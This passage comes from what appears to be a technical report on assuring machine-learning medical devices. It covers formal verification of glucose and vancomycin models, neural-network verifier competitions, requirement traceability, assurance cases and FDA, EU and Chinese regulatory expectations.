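Their requirements for the controller include suspending insulin if actual or predicted glucose falls below a threshold. For the predictor, they required a low average error and wrote eight physiological requirements, such as "Exercise has an inverse effect on the BG value". They added two robustness requirements, one for patients of different ages and sexes and one for external factors such as meals and exercise. They couldn't check the effect of exercise because their data didn't include exercise.

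Bagheri and colleagues took their data from a simulator of type 1 diabetes, which produced a reading every five minutes for 30 virtual patients over 40 days. They removed ten patients whose records contained negative glucose values. They checked the data against 14 data requirements, grouped under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. There were no elderly patients and none over 118 kg, so the data would not support a device for everyone with diabetes. Only 0.14% of samples showed high glucose and 0.11% low glucose. The researchers concluded that the data were unbalanced but still counted the requirement for patients with frequent high and low glucose as met, which seems generous.

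The network received an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data (36 numbers) and predicted six glucose values over the next 30 minutes. Its three layers had 8, 8 and 6 neurons, with 422 parameters in total. The researchers kept it small partly because larger networks are harder to verify.

The network's root mean squared error of 3.03 mg/dL was well within the limit of 12, but it is weak evidence of accuracy at dangerous glucose levels because few samples contained them. A typical error of 30 mg/dL on the 0.25% of samples outside the normal range would contribute only 2.25 to the mean squared error of 9.2. The network could therefore have had a low overall error even if it predicted poorly at the low glucose levels that make insulin dangerous.

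### Errors in the glucose formulas

The researchers had to turn each physiological requirement into a formula before they could use a verifier. Some of the formulas don't match the written requirements.

| Requirement in words | What the formula requires | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose changes by more than a set amount after an insulin dose | At least one later prediction is that much higher than the first | A fall doesn't count |
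| Glucose starts to rise at a specific time after a meal | At least one later prediction is higher than the first | The formula contains no specific time |
| There is a delay before insulin disposes of glucose | The first five predictions are at or beyond the limits of 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the sixth is within them | A patient who stays at 140 violates it |
| Insulin in the blood peaks after a particular time | The same as for the delay | The network doesn't predict insulin |

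The formula for the change in glucose is:

If In₀ ≥ β, then BG_*j* − BG₀ ≥ α for at least one *j* from 1 to 5

Here In₀ is an insulin dose, the BG values are predicted glucose levels, and α and β are thresholds. If α is 20 and a model correctly predicts a fall from 180 to 150 mg/dL, every difference BG_*j* − BG₀ is negative and the prediction fails. A faulty model that predicts a rise to 210 passes. Using |BG_*j* − BG₀| would match the sentence, and using BG₀ − BG_*j* would require a fall, which is what insulin should cause.

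The formula that two requirements share is even less useful. Predictions of 60, 300, 60, 300, 60 and 100 mg/dL at five-minute intervals satisfy it, although no patient's glucose changes like that. Neither a proof of this formula nor a counterexample would be evidence of whether the model has learned how insulin affects glucose.

A verifier can't detect such mistakes because it only compares the network with the formula. The assurance case includes the claim that the formal requirements are a valid version of the original ones. Bagheri and colleagues considered this claim justified because each requirement maps exactly to a formal one, but that mapping does not establish that the two mean the same thing. For each formula, the team could have asked a physician for one prediction that should pass and one that should fail, and checked both by hand before starting the proofs.

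### Changing the ranges and thresholds

The researchers first let each variable range from its lowest to its highest value in the data and took thresholds from the literature, such as a maximum change of 40 mg/dL in five minutes. The network violated every property they checked. The input set, as well as the faulty formulas, may have caused these violations. If the only limits are on individual readings, the set includes hours in which glucose jumps from its lowest to its highest value and back within ten minutes. Such a counterexample may never occur in a patient, and limiting the difference between successive readings would exclude it.

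They then tightened the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error. They also tried a larger network with 128 and 64 neurons in its first two layers, or about 13,400 parameters. These are some of the results, with glucose in mg/dL:

| Glucose in the past hour | Property | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109–180 | Successive values differ by at most 20 | Proved | Proved after 16 days |
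| 211–220 | After insulin, the last prediction is at most 230 | Proved | Proved |
| 212–222 | After insulin, the last prediction is below 220 | Proved | Violated |
| Exactly 180 | After a meal, the last prediction is above 200 | Proved | Proved |
| 180–183 | After a meal, the last prediction is above 200 | Violated | Proved |

The 16-day proof shows how long verification can take, even for a network that is tiny by today's standards. The first verifier, nnenum, stopped with an error on the larger network, so the researchers used another verifier, Marabou.

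Because the insulin formulas don't compare doses, a prediction could rise from 211 to 230 after a dose and still meet the limit of 230. The violation in the last row is also hard to interpret, because the range allows glucose to fall from 183 to 180 during the hour, and a falling trend could justify a lower prediction.

A correct proof remains correct however many thresholds the team tried first, whereas a statistical test repeated until it passes may have passed by luck. But if the team chooses a threshold of 230 because the verifier can prove the requirement at that value, nobody has shown that 230 is safe for the patient. An assessor who sees only "insulin requirement: proved" would be misled.

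ISO/IEC also allows the team to use a verifier to explore open-ended questions, such as how large a domain the model is stable over. For example, the team could find the tightest limit it can prove for each five-minute change, then compare this with a limit that physicians set beforehand. If the tightest limit it can prove is 20 and the physicians chose 15, the requirement remains unproved.

### Proving that repeated doses stay safe

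A proof about a single prediction doesn't show what happens to a patient over days of treatment. Sirman and co-authors address this problem in a 2026 case study of a network that chooses a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours. Too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys. They trained the network on synthetic data. Its inputs are the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

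They use a simplified model of the body in which a dose *D* raises the drug concentration by at most *kD*, where *k* depends on the patient. If *c* is the current concentration, *f*(*c*) the network's dose and *C* the safe limit, the network must satisfy:

For every *c* ≤ *C*, *c* + *k* × *f*(*c*) ≤ *C*

With invented values of 20 mg/L for *C*, 12 mg/L for *c* and 0.01 mg/L per milligram for *k*, the dose must not exceed 800 mg. If every dose follows this rule and each one's effect has peaked before the next, the concentration never exceeds the limit, however many doses the patient receives. Marabou checks that the network follows the rule, and Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, checks the reasoning about repeated doses. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so an error in that result would undermine the whole proof. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification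 in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, 2026) also uses a vancomycin device to show how a proof about a network can be combined with one about the whole system.

This requirement is better than the glucose formulas because it follows from a stated harm. But it covers only overdosing, so a network that never gave antibiotics would satisfy it. The body model also describes a dose taken by mouth, whereas hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

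The printed derivation also contains a mistake. The verifier can't use exact exponentials, so the derivation replaces them with slightly higher or lower numbers, which are meant to keep the estimated peak from being too low. But it swaps the rounding directions between patients who absorb the drug faster than they eliminate it and patients who eliminate it faster than they absorb it. If the software makes the same mistake, the estimated peak could be slightly too low.

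### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on the same questions, with time limits and equally priced hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 regular and 9 extended sets of questions. The 2026 competition had 24 regular and 6 extended sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular questions. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, came a close second. A deliberately simple program that used linear bounds without splitting found 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982.

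| Task | Parameters | Input values | Questions settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Classifying sentences, including medical queries | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Recognising photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Recognising small pictures (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
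| Recognising small pictures with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The collision network has about as many parameters as the larger glucose network, and verifiers had about two minutes per question rather than 16 days. But the collision network has only five inputs, so the comparison makes the newer tools look better than they are. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. The winning verifier settled every question about VGG-16, some of which involved changing only one pixel, but failed on more than a third of the questions about transformers, which were about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16.

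The medical sentences come from a set of queries to health chatbots. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies these as positive or negative. Each proof covers a box in this 30-dimensional space that contains several rewordings of the sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 418 requirements and found counterexamples to 662, so most of the requirements did not hold. The proofs cover only the small network, not the language model that produces the numbers.

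Transformers are hard to verify because they multiply values that depend on the input, so they aren't piecewise linear. The two transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified only about 60% of pictures correctly. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, but the benchmark excludes most cases with known counterexamples, so it may not expose a faulty verifier. Since ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, the winner's 123 proofs are a safer guide to what can be verified.

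Bagheri and colleagues wanted to verify recurrent networks, which process a series step by step and suit glucose readings, but knew of no general tool for this. The developers of α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT now list recurrent networks as supported. Ladner and colleagues describe no recurrent benchmark, so the competition provides little evidence of how well these tools verify such networks. A manufacturer could use a convolutional network instead. Seven verifiers settled all 62 questions about convolutional networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts from a series of sensor readings.

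A new standard format also makes it easier to compare two runs of the same network, so a developer can now directly express the requirement that more insulin must never raise predicted glucose. One new benchmark tests a similar property on the collision networks, and four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50 requirements.

Verifiers are still far from proving the example device's requirements. In the transformer questions, each brightness value could change by 1/255 of its range. On a CT image with a range of 80 HU, that would be about 0.3 HU, whereas a lower dose changes some points by about 15 HU. Another benchmark covers camera movements, including rotations of about 0.00025° in either direction. If each proof covered a range that small, covering head tilts of up to 15° to each side would take 60,000 proofs per scan, or about 17 hours at one second each.

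A learned simulator can describe larger realistic changes. In one benchmark, a network distorts handwritten digits and passes them to a classifier, and the verifier checks both networks together. Six tools resolved all 72 verification questions. For a CT scan, the manufacturer would also need evidence that the simulated changes match those that real scanners produce.

The verifier itself can also be unreliable. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and nnenum, the main verifier in the glucose study, did so 58 times. False proofs are particularly hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most questions in advance. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, although devices use rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until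 then, a manufacturer could run two different verifiers and test the installed model on inputs close to the proved limit.

### Training models for easier proofs

Developers can make proofs easier by including the bounds in training. The total loss can take this form, where κ sets the balance:

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × loss at the worst output that the bounds allow

Training then favours parameters for which even simple bounds give the right answer. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image models trained in a related way. In the table, "proved" means that the model classified the picture correctly and the verifier proved that no permitted change would alter the answer. These are the four models for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes:

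| Permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved | Unresolved after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Proofs still took a lot of computing time. Across the six models, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts reached the time limit, and those attempts took about 35 days of computing in total. The wider network was slightly more accurate at a permitted change of 2/255 but had more than twice as many unresolved cases.

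The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem for a medical device. Ordinary models classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with about 57% for the models trained to withstand changes of 8/255. If similar training lowered the example device's sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.85, the device would miss 50 more bleeds a year at a hospital with 500, even if each remaining flag could be proven stable. The manufacturer should therefore apply the same minimum sensitivity to a model trained for proofs as to any other.

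## Tracing requirements to data, models and test results

A test result or proof supports a requirement only if a reader can tell which model, data and requirement it applies to. Trace links record these connections, and engineers can follow them forwards from a hazard or requirement, or backwards from a failure or piece of code.

Escalona, Koch and Garcia-Borgoñon (2022), in *Lean requirements traceability automation enabled by model-driven engineering*, give an example from software for patient records in reproductive medicine. The software stores each patient's national health number, but new regulations also require a European number for foreign patients. An engineer follows the links forwards from the changed requirement to find the design model, database table and code that need the new field. Engineers can also trace backwards from code to requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018)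 point out in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that if engineers can't link a piece of code to any requirement, they may discover that it is unnecessary or adds a function nobody wanted.

### What to record for a learned model

In conventional software, low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them. For a neural network, Aravantinos and Diehl replace them with everything the training program needs to produce the network: the training data, the network's architecture and a "learning configuration", which includes the loss function, the training settings, the random seed and the software and hardware versions. Together these should identify one trained network, but a second training run can still give slightly different parameters, because parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The manufacturer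 should therefore keep the trained model as well as these inputs.

For the example device, the record could contain:

| Record | Contents | What an engineer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | The kinds and numbers of scans needed, and why | Whether the team planned for a variation |
| Dataset version | Every scan, with its hospital, scanner and settings | Whether the data met the plan |
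| Label version | Who labelled each scan, under which instructions, and any corrections | Whether errors come from one labeller or rule |
| Training code and settings | The learning configuration and any simulated image changes | How the team produced the model |
| Model identity | Version number, flagging threshold and a fingerprint of the parameter file | Whether the team tested the model it sells |
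| Test-set history | Each use of the test scans, with the date, model version and result | Whether the team has adapted the model to the test |
| Acceptance criteria | Each limit, its justification and the date the team set it | Whether the limit came before the result |

The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the file. If a single parameter changes, the code almost certainly changes too.

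Mattioli and colleagues recommend covering each requirement on the learned component with a requirement on the model, the data or both. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* describes a template in which a vertical link connects a data requirement to the system goal that explains it, and horizontal links connect it to related data requirements.

Linking a whole dataset to a general requirement is of little use because it doesn't explain why the team included any particular item. If the device is for adult emergency scans, every training scan fits that description. Aravantinos and Diehl propose putting a "domain coverage model" between the requirement and the data to divide the operating domain into parts. For a car, "urban" might become parts such as "one-way street" and "roundabout". For head CT, one part could be small bleeds in thick slices from a particular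 make of scanner. Each scan then links to the part it represents.

The record should also include abandoned versions. Developers arrive at a network by trial and error, and Aravantinos and Diehl note that knowing the earlier changes is often the only way to understand the final design.

Existing tools can record much of this automatically. According to *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), tools such as MLflow store settings and versions, but the history of individual training samples usually remains incomplete. For example, a loading error could silently skip all the scans from one hospital. The dataset version would still list those scans even though the model never trained on them, and protecting the log from tampering would not help if the log never recorded the error.

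### A trace matrix for the example device

All five rows of the trace matrix below trace to the same hazardous situation, in which a patient with a bleed waits in the ordinary queue. The results are invented. The limit on changed answers would need its own rows.

| Why the device might miss a bleed | Requirement | Data requirement | Implementation | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lower dose adds noise | R1: sensitivity falls by at most 0.05 at doses up to 30% lower | D1: at least 300 training bleeds at a lower dose | Model 2.3 | T1: *U* = 0.03, passed |
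| Thick slices make the bleed fainter | R2: the same limit for slices up to 5 mm | D2: at least 300 training bleeds in slices of 3 mm or more | Model 2.3 | T2: *U* = 0.04, passed |
| Both happen together | R3: the same limit for the combination | D1 and D2 | Model 2.3 | T3: *U* = 0.10, failed |
| Scanners produce different images | R4: sensitivity is at least 0.90 on every scanner type | D3: at least 300 training bleeds per type | Model 2.3 | T4: lowest confidence limit 0.92, passed |
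| The slices that show the bleed are missing | R5: the device shows "Cannot assess" | None | Slice-counting function | T5: correct on all 60 incomplete scans, passed |

In T3, the combination removed the flag from 24 of 300 bleeds and added it to three, so sensitivity fell by 0.07. The team can estimate the effect on patients by following the links forwards to the harm. At a hospital with 500 bleeds a year, 5% of which appear on scans with both variations, about 1.75 more bleeds would go unflagged each year, which exceeds the 1.25 that the requirement allows.

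### Following the failed test backwards

IEC 62304 requires an audit trail for problem reports, change requests and their approval, as Mc Caffery and colleagues note. The team therefore opens a numbered report for T3 and works back through the row:

1. **The test.** If the test program added the noise after averaging five thin slices instead of before, the noise was about 2.2 times too strong (√5). The version of the test program shows which order it used.
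2. **The model.** The fingerprint shows whether the tester loaded model 2.3, and the test log shows the flagging threshold.
3. **The training settings.** The training program may have simulated noise and thick slices separately but never together.
4. **The labels.** Specialists who labelled thick, noisy scans may have missed faint bleeds, which would have taught the model to ignore them.
5. **The data.** The dataset version shows how many training bleeds had both variations.
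6. **The requirements.** D1 and D2 may be inadequate, or R3 may cover scans that even radiologists can't read.

Suppose the team finds no fault in the first four steps. The training set contains 320 bleeds scanned at a lower dose and 410 scanned in thick slices, so it meets D1 and D2. But only 14 bleeds are in both groups, and no data requirement covers the combination.

The shortage is a likely cause, but the records can't prove it. To check, the team could train one version with 300 more bleeds that have both variations and another with 300 more ordinary bleeds, keeping the settings the same. If only the first version does clearly better on fresh test scans, and repeated runs with other random seeds give the same result, the shortage probably caused the failure. Any new version also needs its own evidence for the other rows, because the existing results came from testing model 2.3.

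### Where the chain breaks

R5 traces to a few lines of code that an engineer can read and correct. The matrix has the same entry for R1, R2, R3 and R4, because all four trace to one file of parameters, and nobody can identify which of those parameters make the model tolerate noise.

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) describe a "traceability issue" with learned models. They consider it practically impossible to map automatically adjusted parameters to specific functions, so a learned model can't meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C. They avoid the problem by treating the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. At level D, the lowest level with any objectives, the standard doesn't apply its objectives for low-level requirements, so the missing links no longer prevent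 compliance. This makes sense for software whose failure does little harm, but it doesn't link parameters to functions or help at stricter levels.

### Four proposed repairs

*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) asked whether trace links should point to parts of a neural network or to its training examples. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) links requirements to the training data. Since parameters come from data, a team can trace a parameter to a requirement only by mapping the data to that requirement. Such links are practical, and they revealed the gap in D1 and D2. But they show what the developers tried to teach the model, which may differ from what it learned. For example, the melanoma system that responded to surgeons' ink could have had a perfect link from every photograph to a requirement.

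Explanations of the model's behaviour address that weakness. A heat map, for example, can highlight the parts of a scan that most affected the score. If the highlighted area is a label at the edge of the image, the team has found a shortcut. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues applied explanation methods to a model that advises when to take patients off a ventilator. They concluded that explanations are valuable evidence but can't assure safety by themselves. An explanation of one scan reveals little about the next, and a plausible heat map can accompany a wrong answer. Heat maps also don't identify which parameters implement R1.

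A team can instead split the system into smaller components. In the example device, one model could mark every point that looks like blood, and ordinary code could then add up the volume and compare it with a limit. The volume rule would be fully traceable, and testers could check the markings separately. However, specialists would have to outline the bleeds in the training scans, which takes much longer than labelling each scan, and requirements still couldn't be traced through the inside of the model. Aravantinos and Diehl doubt that such splitting generally works, because developers use neural networks precisely for problems that engineers have failed to break into parts they can program. This is a good reason not to expect complete decomposition, but partial decomposition can still make errors easier to locate.

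The remaining option is to state the gap in an assurance case and argue that the other evidence is sufficient. A manufacturer probably needs to do this whichever of the other options it uses, because none of them links a requirement to the parameters that implement it.

### How an assurance case differs from a matrix

A trace link records that two items belong together, whereas an assurance case contains the actual argument. Aravantinos and Diehl describe the trace link as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, because it makes people think about a justification without requiring them to write one down.

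In *A Pattern for Arguing the Assurance of Machine Learning in Medical Diagnosis Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) started from the argument implicit in published work on diagnosing retinal disease, which was roughly that a model is good enough to use if it matches experts on test images. They identified what this leaves out and developed a pattern, a reusable argument that a developer completes for a particular model and clinical setting. They drew it in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses diagrams to connect claims to the reasoning and evidence behind them. In a related paper, *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, Picardi and Habli explain that such a pattern should clarify the clinical context, not just focus on meeting or exceeding performance measures.

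Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) developed argument templates for autonomous systems that make two further elements explicit. A *side claim* explains why the evidence supports the main claim. A *defeater* is a reason for doubt, which the team has to answer or accept openly. It can be a reason to believe that the claim is false or a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support it. For R1, such an argument could include:

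- **Claim:** In the intended emergency departments, a dose up to 30% lower reduces the model's sensitivity by at most 0.05.
- **Evidence:** T1, with *U* = 0.03.
- **Side claims:** The simulated noise resembles real noise at a lower dose. The test patients resemble those in the intended hospitals. The tested model is the one on sale.
- **Answered doubt:** The simulation might be unrealistic. The team compared it with real scans of an artificial head on four scanner types.
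- **Remaining doubt:** Nobody can identify the parameters that produce this tolerance. The claim therefore depends on testing, and the model may react badly to noise of a kind that the team didn't simulate.

In the matrix, all of this is a single row that ends in "passed".

Critics of trace matrices object that a complete matrix can hide weak reasoning, as happened with R3. Before T3, its row had a data requirement, a model version and a planned test, so a reviewer looking for empty cells would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was the unstated assumption that D1 and D2 together covered the combination. A written justification like those in the York lane-detection study could have exposed it.

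An assurance case can also contain errors, such as the mismatched formulas in the glucose predictor's case. Omissions can be harder to notice in a long argument than in a traceability matrix, where software can list every requirement that has no test. An assurance case and a matrix are therefore more useful together, with each piece of evidence in the case linked to a row of the matrix.

### Recovering missing links automatically

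Many projects have incomplete or outdated links, so researchers have tried to recover them with language models. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on three software projects. One is iTrust, a healthcare program with 131 requirements and 226 code files. Only 286 of the 29,606 possible requirement-file pairs are true links.

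All the methods in the table used GPT-5. The retrieval method selected the 20 files most similar to each requirement, then asked the model about each file. The other methods gave the model all the code. In the "debate" versions, one copy of the model argued for links, another argued against them, and a third decided. A cautious prompt asked only whether links existed, while a broad prompt told the model to prefer false links to missed ones.

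| Method on iTrust | True links found | False links | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, cautious prompt | 137 | 304 | 31.0% | 47.9% |
| Entire code, cautious prompt | 184 | 426 | 30.2% | 64.3% |
| Entire code, broad prompt | 245 | 1,874 | 11.6% | 85.7% |
| Debate, cautious prompt | 213 | 681 | 23.8% | 74.4% |
| Debate, broad prompt | 227 | 1,286 | 15.0% | 79.4% |

Retrieval could have found at most 152 of the links, because the files for the others were not among the 20 it selected. The method with the highest recall still missed 41 links, and almost nine in ten of its suggestions were wrong. Even so, at one minute per pair, checking its 2,119 suggestions would take about 35 hours, compared with 493 hours for all the pairs. The study used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

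The wording of requirements also affects the results. Hey and Frattini (2026), in *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, looked for 28 types of quality defect in 189 use cases from iTrust and a tourism program, then ran five methods for recovering trace links. Long steps, negatives and pronouns that refer to earlier text tended to make recovery worse. Implementation details tended to improve it slightly, although writing guides usually count them as a defect. Precision was also higher for use cases with many true links, perhaps partly because a random guess is more likely to be right when there are more correct answers.

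Links between documents seem easier to recover than links to code. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) reports a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.93 for links from use cases to test cases in a healthcare dataset, and 0.41 and 0.84 for links between healthcare requirements and regulations. Small changes of wording in the prompt had large effects. On aerospace requirements, asking whether a design "directly" fulfils a requirement raised one model's precision from 0.38 to 0.49, but the same word seems to have led a smaller model to reject nearly every link. Alturayeif and colleagues conclude that people still have to review the suggested links.

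Checking existing links can be much more accurate. *TVR* (Niu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge 2,132 pairs of requirements from a car maker's system and was right in 98.87% of cases. The method also proposed 502 missing links, of which 85.50% were correct and about 73 were wrong. The requirements all concerned vehicle fault codes and followed four sentence patterns, so they were easier to judge than the more varied wording of a typical device file. The 85.50% also doesn't measure how many missing links the method failed to find.

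New tools can make tracing harder. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), a survey, found that systems which generate tests entirely with language models do not record which requirement each test came from. Recovery methods can only try to reconstruct these links. *ReqToCode* (2026) criticises all such methods for working retrospectively and proposes building the links into the code from the start.

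The same approach suits learned models. None of these recovery studies tried to link a requirement to training scans or model parameters. But a training program can easily save the dataset version, the settings and the model's fingerprint each time it runs, so the manufacturer has little reason to reconstruct those links afterwards. Automated recovery is more useful for the ordinary code around the model, where it can suggest missing links for an engineer to check.

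## What regulators and standards require before approval

The United States, the European Union and China all expect evidence that a machine learning model works in its intended setting. None of them sets a general numerical limit on how far its performance may drop when its inputs change, so the manufacturer has to propose a limit and justify it to the regulator.

| Document | Force in December 2026 | What it asks for on robustness |
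|---|---|---|
| US quality-system rule | Binding | Verifiable requirements and acceptance criteria, with no mention of robustness |
| US rule for imaging triage software | Binding | Results for subsets of patients and image settings |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Advice, not final | An assessment of foreseeable changes, where the risk justifies it |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | None | Possible tests, for comment |
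| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Repeatability, reliability and performance suited to the intended use |
| EU AI Act | Applies to AI in devices from August 2028 | An appropriate level of robustness, tested against thresholds set in advance |
| Chinese guideline on AI devices | Advice | Performance tests that include robustness, and a traceability analysis |
| IEC 62304 | Voluntary standard | Testable, traceable software requirements |

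### Binding rules in the United States

Since 2 February 2026, American manufacturers have had to follow a quality-system rule that incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management at device makers. Under that standard, a device's requirements must be complete, unambiguous and verifiable, and must take account of the risk analysis. The manufacturer must plan how to trace the design back to these requirements. Its test plans must include acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, a reason for the sample size.

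The rule can lead to a robustness requirement even though it doesn't mention robustness. If the risk analysis for the example device shows that noise can remove a flag, the manufacturer has to reflect that finding in a verifiable requirement.

Some types of device also have binding *special controls*. The example device would fall under those for imaging triage software (21 CFR 892.2080). The manufacturer must specify its performance tests in advance. The test data must contain enough cases to give a confidence interval for each important subset, including subsets defined by how the images were acquired. The manufacturer must also supply suitable software documentation, such as a hazard analysis, a traceability analysis and pass/fail criteria.

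These controls come close to a robustness requirement, because dose and slice thickness are acquisition settings. But they only require the manufacturer to report how well the device performs on thick slices, and don't set a minimum sensitivity.

FDA's nonbinding 2023 guidance on software in device applications recommends submitting the software requirements, the risk file and the test results, with more detail for riskier software.

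### FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices

The most detailed American guidance on machine learning models is FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), released in January of that year. Manufacturers may use another approach if it satisfies the law. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that completing it was among FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The draft cites the old quality-system rule, so those references will need updating.

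FDA's main recommendation on robustness, a single sentence, is that manufacturers should assess how well the model copes with reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use, "as appropriate, based on risk associated with these changes". For the example device, lower doses and thicker slices are clearly foreseeable. But FDA doesn't specify what range to test or how much performance may drop, so a manufacturer could test doses only 5% below normal and argue that this was appropriate. A reviewer would have to notice the narrow range and object.

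The advice on study design is much more specific. Success criteria should be clinically justified and fixed before the study begins, and developers should not see the test data. FDA generally doesn't accept a primary analysis that ignores statistical uncertainty. It typically uses two-sided 95% confidence intervals, which leave a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the example device's tests allowed 5%. With nine lost flags and three gained among 300 bleeds, using 2.5% raises *U* from 0.039 to about 0.043, still within the device's limit of 0.05. If the true loss is 2 points, the number of bleeds needed for an 80% chance of passing rises from about 270 to about 345.

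FDA also recommends reporting results for subgroups, including those defined by patients' age and sex, the clinical site and the equipment. The study needs enough patients to prove performance in a subgroup only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. Suppose a test includes 20 bleeds from one make of scanner and the device flags 19. Its sensitivity is 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.75 to nearly 1. That result would be worth reporting, but because the interval extends well below 0.90, it wouldn't show that the example device meets its requirement of at least 0.90 on every scanner type.

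Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Even geographically diverse sites could all use the same make of scanner.

The draft also covers *repeatability*, how closely repeated measurements agree under the same conditions, and *reproducibility*, how closely they agree under different, specified conditions. FDA notes that image classifiers can be sensitive to rotation, changes in light and random noise. When repeated measurements aren't feasible, for instance because each CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, FDA says manufacturers can use phantoms or simulated data instead.

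The example device's "Cannot assess" message could make it score better only because it discards the difficult cases. FDA illustrates this problem with two hypothetical skin-disease devices that use the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more images as low quality. FDA recommends repeating the analysis on the assumption that the model would have got every rejected case wrong. If the example device rejects 20 of 300 scans with a bleed and flags 270 of the other 280, its sensitivity is 0.96 when the rejected scans are left out and 0.90 when they are counted as missed.

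For traceability, FDA asks manufacturers to identify which version of the model they tested, how it differs from the version on sale, and how the differences might affect safety. Manufacturers should also describe the model in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one. FDA doesn't ask them to link each requirement to the parameters that implement it, which would be impossible.

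### The discussion paper on generative AI

FDA's August 2026 paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* outlines a "competency assessment". The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it doesn't set out what evidence future applications should contain.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is considering rating risk on one scale for how independently the software acts and another for how severe the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A program that scores a patient's risk of future heart disease is less directive than one that sends a patient to the emergency department. A conversation can become more directive as it goes on, so testing only the first answer could understate the risk.

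Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements that the benchmark tests might cover. The robustness element involves repeated runs, paraphrased questions, reordered inputs and long conversations. Another element compares subgroups, such as people with different dialects or literacy levels. Excessive refusal would also count as a failure in tests of whether a device stays within its purpose, for the same reason that the MRI assistant's requirement limits refusals.

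FDA would expect manufacturers to set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance. The people or language models that judge the answers would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. After the benchmark tests, FDA might ask for anything from an analysis of old cases to a prospective clinical study. One option in between is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a hospital but nobody sees its outputs during care.

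Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that evidence could increase with risk, but FDA doesn't say how much evidence it would expect at each risk level or how the levels relate to the three existing device classes. The discussion paper also doesn't explain how to write design requirements for devices whose outputs vary. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) argues that this question should come before risk and testing, because acceptance criteria should come from the design requirements. A paraphrase test, for example, needs a rule for when two differently worded answers count as the same advice, and an allowed rate of disagreement based on the harm that disagreement could cause.

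Industry has objected to the idea of competency itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks FDA to evaluate specific tasks under defined conditions of use and to identify where a device is unreliable. The Chamber also fears that a small difference in how FDA rates a device could greatly change what the manufacturer has to do. It represents device makers and model developers, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but its argument for task-specific tests is sound because an average can hide poor performance on a dangerous task.

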